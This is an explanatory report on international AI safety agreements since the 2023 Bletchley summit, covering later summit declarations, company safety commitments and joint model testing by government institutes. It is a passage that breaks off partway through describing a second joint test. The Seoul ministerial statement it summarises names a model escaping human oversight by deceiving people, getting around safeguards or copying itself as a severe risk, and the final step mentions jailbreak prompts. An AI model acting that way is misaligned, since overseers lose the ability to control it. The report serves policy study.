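# International AI safety agreements after the 2023 Bletchley summit: how the multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral arrangements fit together

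## The Bletchley Declaration and the kinds of agreement it names

International AI safety agreements are arrangements governments make to try to deal jointly with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They range from treaties to joint statements, and from arrangements open to every country to those between just two government agencies. Most date from after November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a short political text on the risks of the most capable AI systems. They promised, among other things, to support an international research network that would fit together with all other arrangements, existing or future. That promise is a useful standard for assessing what governments have set up since.

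### The summit and the signatories

The summit brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its organisers had published five objectives in September, the first two being a shared understanding of the risks and a process for working on them across borders. Britain released the Declaration on the opening day, according to James and Suleiman's Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023), so officials must have settled the wording beforehand.

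On the second day, ten countries and several leading AI companies backed a plan for government agencies to test new models, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The declaration, which was more general, had 29 adherents. The countries present also agreed to support a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

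The official text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of the countries represented. By region they were:

- Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Ukraine and Türkiye, with the European Union as a body
- Asia and the Pacific: China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines and Australia
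- The Americas: the United States, Canada, Brazil and Chile
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The figure of 29 signatories in articles from 2023, such as Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, includes the European Union.

The Declaration first discusses AI in general, including its use in housing, employment and health care, and concerns such as bias and privacy. It then narrows to "frontier AI". Before the summit, the British government had defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that could do a wide variety of tasks and were at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The Declaration's negotiated wording is broader because it adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". For example,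 a system that only designs proteins falls outside the British definition but could fall within the Declaration's.

Both versions use "today's most advanced models" as the benchmark and set no threshold for computing power or test performance. If "today" means November 2023, the class grows every year and already includes many models that nobody would call frontier models. If "today" means whenever the text is read, the class stays small, but a model can drop out of it without becoming less dangerous. Governments and companies have mostly used the term in the second sense.

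The signatories thought the danger from such systems came mainly from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what their makers wanted. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### What the signatories resolved to do

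The declaration's undertakings are brief and begin with a two-part agenda. The governments are to work together to identify AI safety risks "of shared concern", build a common scientific understanding of them, and keep that understanding up to date as the systems improve. Each government also has a task at home, "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". These policies would include more openness from the companies that develop frontier models, along with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise within government.

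"Respective" is the important word there. The signatories would collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That last phrase also appears in a passage on how countries might classify risks. The declaration uses "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice.

The Declaration left countries this latitude for a good reason. Governments at the summit described domestic approaches as different as the EU's AI Act, an American executive order with voluntary measures, and China's own governance framework, and many participants held that national systems could work together without being uniform. Some of these governments would probably not have signed a text that required a single approach. But this latitude also means that a country with a strict licensing law and a country that relies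 on companies' promises can both say they are following the Declaration, and it is hard to name a policy that would clearly violate it.

After setting out the agenda, the signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network for research on the safety of frontier AI. They wanted it to be one that "encompasses and complements" other collaboration, whether "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral", and whether it already existed or was still to come. The network was meant to give policy makers the best available science.

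The Declaration's research network had a good deal of existing collaboration to fit around. The UK Government summary of the discussions mentions the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries; a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency; a code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of large advanced economies; the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations; a UN advisory body; and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Only some of this was research, and the Declaration's sentence covers a research network, so even on a generous reading it does not give the network the job of coordinating rules.

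Taken literally, "encompass" would require the network to have room for every group working on frontier safety research, whichever governments backed it. That calls for rules on who may join and some way for a closed group's findings to reach everyone else. "Complement" means supplying what those groups lack, which presupposes that they and the network remain separate. Somebody then has to track who is studying what, notice gaps and duplicated work, and persuade one body to leave a subject to another.

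The verbs "encompasses" and "complements" are slightly at odds, since a network that includes all other collaboration cannot easily also supply what that collaboration lacks. Including all of it would be especially hard where research touches on national security, because two allies may be willing to share results only with each other. "Network" could also simply mean the sum of all such research anywhere, in which case it encompasses everything by definition and no government has to do anything.

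Participants' statements at the time suggest modest aims for coordination. Ministers noted "the potential for complementarity" between Bengio's report and the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental group. Participants encouraged these organisations to talk to one another to achieve this, but no one was made responsible for ensuring that they did.

The Declaration has no provision for that job either. It creates no institution to run the network and sets no budget or deadline. The only future date it mentions is 2024, when the participants hope to meet again. It also has no rule for ranking agreements. Some treaties have one, such as the United Nations Charter, whose Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other international agreement. Without such a rule, if a UN panel and a group of allies recommend different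 ways to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, each government can follow whichever it prefers. The omission may well have been deliberate, or at least convenient, since choosing a host or hierarchy would have meant choosing between the UN and smaller forums.

### Multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral

The terms "multilateral", "plurilateral" and "bilateral" describe who takes part in a collaboration. A bilateral arrangement is between two governments or their agencies. One example is a tax treaty under which someone who lives in one country and works in another does not pay full income tax in both.

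Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, a guide for lawyers, defines "multilateral" as "between several states". In debates on AI governance, the word usually has a stricter meaning, which is open in principle to all states, as the United Nations is. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency whose rules let a letter with a Kenyan stamp reach an address in Chile, is multilateral in this stricter sense.

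"Plurilateral" comes from trade law. The 1994 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization distinguishes multilateral trade agreements, which bind every member, from plurilateral ones, which bind only the members that accept them. The best known plurilateral agreement covers government procurement and lets firms from one participating country bid for public contracts in another. Outside trade, the word has come to mean any arrangement among a limited group of more than two states that share a purpose, such as the G7. The Bletchley signatories used the word without defining it.

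By these definitions, the Declaration is plurilateral. Britain chose whom to invite, and more than 160 of the UN's 193 member states have not joined in their own right. The signatories promised to "broaden" their cooperation to further countries, and New Zealand joined later, but the Declaration contains no procedure for joining.

### What would make the text binding

Whether an agreement is multilateral, plurilateral or bilateral has no bearing on its legal force. Two governments or fifty can sign a treaty or issue a press statement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document titled "declaration" or "memorandum of understanding" may therefore be a treaty. A companion convention of 1986 extends the definition to agreements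 with international organisations, which matters for a text that the European Union has joined.

Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether its participants intended to bind themselves. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to determine that intention. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented the first five draft conclusions in June 2026 in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Under the draft, the reader of an agreement first looks for an express statement of intention. A clause saying that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, the reader infers the intention from the other elements taken together, including the circumstances of adoption and what the participants did afterwards. The draft is provisional,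 and a list of indicators is still to come.

The Declaration has no clause saying whether it is binding, so it falls under the second step. Some members of the Commission warned against treating the lack of a disclaimer as a sign that a text is binding.

Wording is part of the evidence. Hill (2024), in *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, set the vocabulary of treaties beside that of non-binding texts. Some of the pairs are:

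| In a treaty | In a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | accept, approve, decide |
| parties | participants |
| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into effect |

Hill also recommended "intend to" and "seek to" for texts that should not bind. These English drafting conventions do not hold everywhere; some states use the title "memorandum of understanding" for binding agreements too. "Resolve" is not in the table, but it belongs with "intend" because both verbs describe the speaker's determination to act, whereas "shall" imposes a duty. The Declaration uses "resolve" four times and never uses "shall", and none of the signatories "agree" or "undertake" to do anything.

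The signatories "resolve to support" the network, which is at least a promise about future conduct. But the declaration doesn't specify how much support each government must give, or when, so there is no way to tell when one has failed to give it.

In a close precedent, *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice considered whether Chile had a duty to negotiate with landlocked Bolivia over access to the Pacific. The two countries' presidents had signed a joint declaration at Charaña in 1975, undertaking "to continue the dialogue, at different levels" on problems that included Bolivia's lack of a coast. Bolivia argued that this was a treaty. The court accepted that it could have been one if the two countries had intended to be bound. But it concluded from the declaration's overall language that it was a political document, despite the presidents' signatures,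 and that a promise of further dialogue did not oblige Chile to negotiate. The Bletchley Declaration's "resolve to support" a network is no firmer than "continue the dialogue", so by the same reasoning it creates no legal duty.

The vote in that case was twelve to three. Judge Robinson, dissenting, thought that an expression of willingness could become an obligation if the circumstances showed an intention to be bound, and he found such an intention at Charaña. His approach would not make the Bletchley sentence binding, because the circumstances there, like the wording, suggest no such intention. The British government published the Declaration as a "policy paper", and the text has no provisions on ratification or settling disputes.

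Another sentence of the Declaration sounds tougher and contains the word "must", but no government promises in it to enforce anything. The signatories only affirm that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities", who did not sign the Declaration, "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". In a report to the International Law Commission (2025), its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, separated documents that include an undertaking to do something from documents that merely state facts or positions, and he left the latter out of his study even of non-binding agreements. By that standard, the network sentence is a non-binding commitment, while the sentence on developers does not commit the signatories to anything.

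A binding version of the network promise might read: "Each Party shall contribute annually to the budget of the Network and shall report the results of its tests to the Secretariat." A court could decide whether a state had complied.

Repeating a non-binding statement does not obviously make it binding. Bolivia also argued that decades of Chilean statements had together created a duty, even if no single one had. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) reports that the judges rejected this argument because none of the instruments created an obligation by itself, and adding them up did not change the result. A later summit communiqué that only repeats the Bletchley language therefore does not change its signatories' legal obligations. Such texts can still have some legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states understand a treaty they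 have made elsewhere.

In ordinary diplomatic practice, a declaration announces shared views and aims, often among many governments, and leaves open who will do what. A memorandum of understanding is a working document. DFAT's *Australia’s practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry, describes it as the most common form of text below treaty status, and describes the purpose of such texts as making a political commitment without legal rights or obligations. In a typical example, the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution* with Qatar, the two sides are "participants" who "express their understanding", and their tasks include sharing analysis and organising events. A memorandum can thus be far more specific than a declaration without being any more binding.

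A treaty creates duties under international law, and a state that breaches them is legally responsible to the other parties. A treaty also takes more work than a memorandum. The steps in the UK Government's *UK Treaties* include formal authority for the person who signs, instruments of ratification (the documents by which a state consents to be bound), publication, presentation to Parliament and registration with the UN. Governments that want an agreement in place within months therefore have a reason to prefer a memorandum.

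### Reception in 2023

The British government, quoted in McCarron's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, said the text fulfilled "key summit objectives" by establishing shared agreement on the risks and a way forward. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, saw its significance mainly in the follow-up meetings that South Korea and France had agreed to host. She hoped countries would "put aside the political scramble" over who leads on AI regulation.

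Critics mostly complained that the Declaration was vague. *Major world powers sign up to the Bletchley Declaration on AI*, a report on the technology site Neowin, called the text "quite shallow and general", though acceptable as a starting point. Lawyers at Bird & Bird wanted to know how it would turn into specific policy. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, argued that open-source developers were close behind the big companies and would not follow the guidelines. The Declaration only encourages developers to be transparent, so it gives them few rules to break, but Thacker's objection holds against any scheme that works through a handful of large firms. The summit's participants had also debated the risks of open models without settling the matter.

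In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, welcomed the consensus that frontier systems carried significant risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it "tremendously heartening" that countries as varied as Kenya, the United States and China had signed, but cautioned that the safety policies six leading companies had just released still lacked key detail and that methods for evaluating powerful models were immature. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that attention to frontier systems must not detract from addressing the harm that existing systems were doing to vulnerable communities.

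Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "the test" would be cooperation on concrete governance steps. One proposed step was for the next summit, in South Korea, to work out which safety standards have to be international and which each country can decide for itself, a question the phrase about national circumstances had left open.

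## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments came closest to taking up that question at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. They met again in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit ended with a new, non-binding declaration. If these declarations build on one another, each should follow up on at least some of the promises in the previous one.

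### Seoul's two texts

Leaders signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from a larger group of countries signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) includes both texts.

The leaders' declaration has only 11 signatories: the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. They described themselves as the leaders "gathered" that day, so the list is probably short because few were invited, not because other governments refused to sign. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Much like the Bletchley signatories, they recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. But they left out Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm and did not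 mention severe risks. They also annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of government testing institutes.

The ministers' statement, signed by 27 countries and the EU, is far more specific. It describes two ways a frontier model could pose a severe risk. The model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Both descriptions are more precise than Bletchley's wording, but the statement does not give cybersecurity or disinformation, two of Bletchley's main concerns, as examples of severe risks.

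The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without steps to reduce them. One threshold might be that a model can give a chemistry graduate real help in making a nerve agent. A developer whose model crossed it would need stronger safeguards before release. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. But the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so achieving it would have produced only a draft to discuss.

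China signed neither text. Two other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, Brazil and Ireland, were also missing from the ministers' list, which added Mexico and New Zealand. The summit documents do not explain the three absences. The Chinese government might have found the leaders' pledge to "protect and promote democratic values" hard to sign, but the ministers' statement has no such phrase.

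### What the companies promised at Seoul

The most concrete result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to and the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. The signatories included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, although China's government had not endorsed the summit's texts.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, a little under nine months later. The UK government said the framework would explain how the company measured the risks of its frontier models, at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and how the company would keep its models below that point. If no safeguard could keep a model below it, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

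AGORA's full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the promises under three outcomes. The companies are to manage risk, to hold themselves accountable (for example, by assigning responsibility for safety to particular people), and to be open with outsiders about how they do both.

The promise to stop is stronger than anything governments have said at these summits about their own conduct. But each company chooses its own thresholds and takes input from trusted parties, including its home government, only "as appropriate", a phrase also used at Bletchley. A company that sets a very high threshold can keep its promise while releasing a model that its competitors would hold back. The thresholds the ministers were planning would have dealt with this if the ministers had finished them and companies had adopted them.

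Some people doubted from the start that voluntary promises would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio thought regulation would have to accompany them. It also noted that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release but that, according to Politico, three had yet to do so by late April 2024.

Assessments of whether the companies kept their promise differ. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported a week after the Paris summit that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it. In *France’s AI Action Summit*, published the same month, a researcher at CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that many signatories had complied. Both assessments can be right if the researcher counted any company that had published a framework, while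 the Midas Project counted only those whose frameworks had all the promised parts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list of the frameworks. The undated version of this list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, which METR lists separately from the frontier policies. Six of these eight companies were among the original 16 signatories, so more than a third of that group had not met the central requirement. The other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris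 summit opened.

These reviews mostly compare companies' documents with their promises. They cannot show whether a company would abandon a valuable model that crossed its threshold, and the commitments give no outside body the power to check.

### Paris and the two refusals

France renamed the "safety" summit the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*.

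Published counts of the Paris statement's signatories differ. The list from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories, made up of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS gave 61, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gave 63. Late additions may account for some of the difference. China and India signed. Six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

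The signatories had six priorities, among them wider access to AI, jobs and environmental sustainability. Some of them launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the group welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They also wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety. But the statement does not mention severe risks from frontier AI or include the proposals on thresholds that ministers had planned. Its signatories "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits but do not address whether companies had published their frameworks, which were due by that day. They did promise to keep addressing the risk to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation.

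One sentence of the Paris statement returns to the Bletchley idea of complementary arrangements. In it, the signatories committed to starting two United Nations bodies on AI and to aligning existing efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication", but, as at Bletchley, they put nobody in charge of coordinating those efforts.

A British government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the government agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington's lead, and Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was hard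 to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Tim Flagg, who heads the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the United States.

The American government did not explain its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS wrote that it had reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris suggests that it would not have accepted a text with more on safety either. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance said in remarks broadcast by Shivaram (2025), an NPR correspondent, adding that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". So one government found the text too thin on security, while the American government probably wanted less of what it contained, and no single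 revision would obviously have satisfied both.

### New Delhi

A year later both governments signed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

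The declaration is mostly about sharing AI's benefits through cheaper access to computing, training for workers, energy efficiency and AI for scientific research. The endorsers devote two paragraphs to "Secure and Trusted AI", noting that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognising the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Developers in countries without a testing institute could find it useful, but whether it will help with the most capable models depends on what people contribute.

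The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", and it does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The New Delhi text also leaves out "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" and the United Nations. The omissions cover most of what had reportedly bothered the American government a year earlier. The drafters may well have removed this language to get the United States to sign, which it did. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain by the reasons it gave, because the New Delhi text is less clear about global governance than the Paris one and addresses national security in hardly more depth.

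Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), concerns evidence about how people use AI. That evidence would help a government plan for changes in employment, but it does not set a limit on dangerous capabilities, so these commitments are separate from the Seoul ones and do not update them.

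### How the wording changed

The table pairs a short quotation on safety from each text with what its signatories changed. The Seoul ministers' text has its own row because it went well beyond their leaders' text.

| Text | Wording | Kept, added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Starting point for the series |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | "interrelated goals" | Kept developers' responsibility; added innovation and inclusivity as equal aims; dropped catastrophic harm |
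| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "capabilities that could pose severe risks" | Added two kinds of severe risk and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Kept safety as a general aim; added energy and jobs; dropped severe risks and thresholds |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Kept security and trust; added shared tools; dropped "safety" and all reference to earlier summits |

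Seoul was the only summit where governments built on an earlier text. Ministers there narrowed Bletchley's general concern to two specific dangers and agreed to work on risk thresholds by a set date. At Paris, governments thanked their predecessors but did not take up that task, and at New Delhi they did neither. None of the later signatories withdrew anything, so a government that wants to return to thresholds can still cite the 2024 statement by 27 countries and the EU. It would have to revive the idea, however, because the later summits did not continue the work.

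### Did the wider agenda help or hurt?

Many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit thought the Paris summit had squandered its progress. CSIS described their "extreme disappointment" that leaders talked about speeding up AI when the models' capabilities and risks had grown enormously since Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". People who already took loss of control seriously discussed it at side events, and the scientists' safety report came out a week before the summit. CSIS observed that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That slightly overstates the change in Paris, where the word still appeared, but it describes the New Delhi documents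 exactly.

The first argument for the wider agenda is that it attracts more countries. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so a meeting about testing such models offers them little. They have more reason to send a minister if the agenda includes access to computing power and training for officials. Three African countries endorsed the main text at Bletchley, none endorsed the leaders' text at Seoul, seven endorsed the main text at Paris and 12 did so at New Delhi. Their participation could matter for safety later, since a developer could avoid a rule that applied in only a few countries by moving its data centres elsewhere.

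The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, so nobody knows how many more governments would have signed a text about catastrophic harm if asked. The narrow agenda at Bletchley also secured signatures from both the United States and China, which the broader one in Paris did not. The American government changed in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits, so some of the retreat from safety would probably have happened whatever agenda France and India had chosen.

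The wider agenda seems to have brought in countries that would have been hard to interest in a narrow one, but much of the content was lost. Governments that endorsed the New Delhi text accepted no task concerning severe risks. The gain is therefore mostly potential, and depends on a later host using the larger gathering to propose such a task again.

### Geneva in 2027

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on UN bodies and other existing forums. But Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

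The Geneva theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe" has returned, but it applies to how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The published aims do not mention frontier models, thresholds or the Seoul commitments, though the organisers have deliberately left the framework open to respond to new developments.

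Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the European particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate in charge of carrying out the plans. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about six million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results. The government wants partnerships and "joint approaches" that last beyond the summit.

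A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will let governments, companies, researchers and civil society make suggestions before the summit, and outside groups have already begun. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where participants from five regions discussed what the summit should put first and what kind of accountability would make its commitments meaningful. The Seoul commitments would be an obvious place to start, since the companies' deadline will have passed more than two years before the summit.

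## The network of government AI testing institutes

The statement of intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration led to a network of government institutes that test AI models together and publish advice on testing. It is the arrangement closest to the research network promised at Bletchley. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

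### From Seoul to San Francisco

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the 11 signatories declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and creating tests together. They also hoped to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could run another's test and interpret the result. This goal is much more manageable than the one governments had at Bletchley, where they wanted whole collaborations to complement each other.

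"Key partners" is narrower than Bletchley's "internationally inclusive", and the membership changed before the Network began. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members. But in September 2024 American officials confirmed that Kenya, which had not signed, would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026.

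The network's members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Their mission statement describes their institutes as "technical organisations" and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each area is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The four areas do not include monitoring safety incidents, which the Seoul signatories had listed as a possible step.

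The members also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as faked images, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, but the $11 million total seems to count only the first year. Governments pledged this money through their own agencies rather than to a common fund.

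On the same occasion, the American government announced its own task force to test models for national security risks, with members from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency. The most sensitive testing therefore stayed outside the Network from the start.

### One regulator and nine others

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023 to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, as TIME reported. Other governments set up institutes too, but gave them different positions and powers.

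The EU's member, the AI Office, is a regulator within the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate its models, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. None of the other institutes has comparable powers.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry with voluntary standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the technology ministry. It tests models before release when developers agree, but it cannot force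 them to take part.

Others are closer to research offices. Singapore's institute is based at a university, and South Korea's at a state-funded electronics research institute. France's, INESIA, coordinates existing public bodies. Australia first took part through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which says that groups such as the national science agency's data unit and the Gradient Institute did the technical work for the 2025 tests. By July 2026 Australia had an AI Safety Institute, which contributed to the Network's guidance.

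These differences would matter if a joint test showed that a model gave real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The European Commission could open a case against the developer. The British and American institutes could warn the company and their own governments, while a university-based institute could do little more than report its findings.

### The pilot, and why three institutes got three scores

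The Network ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024 to find out how much institutes' results differ when they test the same model, since a government cannot tell which of two conflicting results to believe. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Britain and the United States already had a bilateral memorandum on testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three sets of questions: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a test of knowledge in 14 languages.

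The model scored 96.4% on the mathematics problems in the American team's tests, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's written reasoning, and that their software extracted its final answers in different ways. These differences accounted for most of the gap, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the teams fixed them.

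The reading comprehension results were harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team wrote more detailed ones and had it reason step by step. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 82.7 in the American test. The American team had come closer to measuring the best the model could do. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation".

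This matters for the risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. If governments had agreed on a threshold of 80 for some dangerous skill, the same model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. To share a threshold, governments would need to use the same testing method, or at least agree on how hard testers should try to elicit the skill.

Only the American team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The teams concluded that native speakers should help with the next round.

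### A joint test step by step

They did so in the second exercise. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) first presented it on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. All members except the United States are named as participants. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, which is summarised below.

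1. The institutes chose two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and 699 prompts from three existing collections. The prompts tested whether a model would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or violations of intellectual property, and whether it would resist "jailbreaking", meaning tricks that get round its safeguards.
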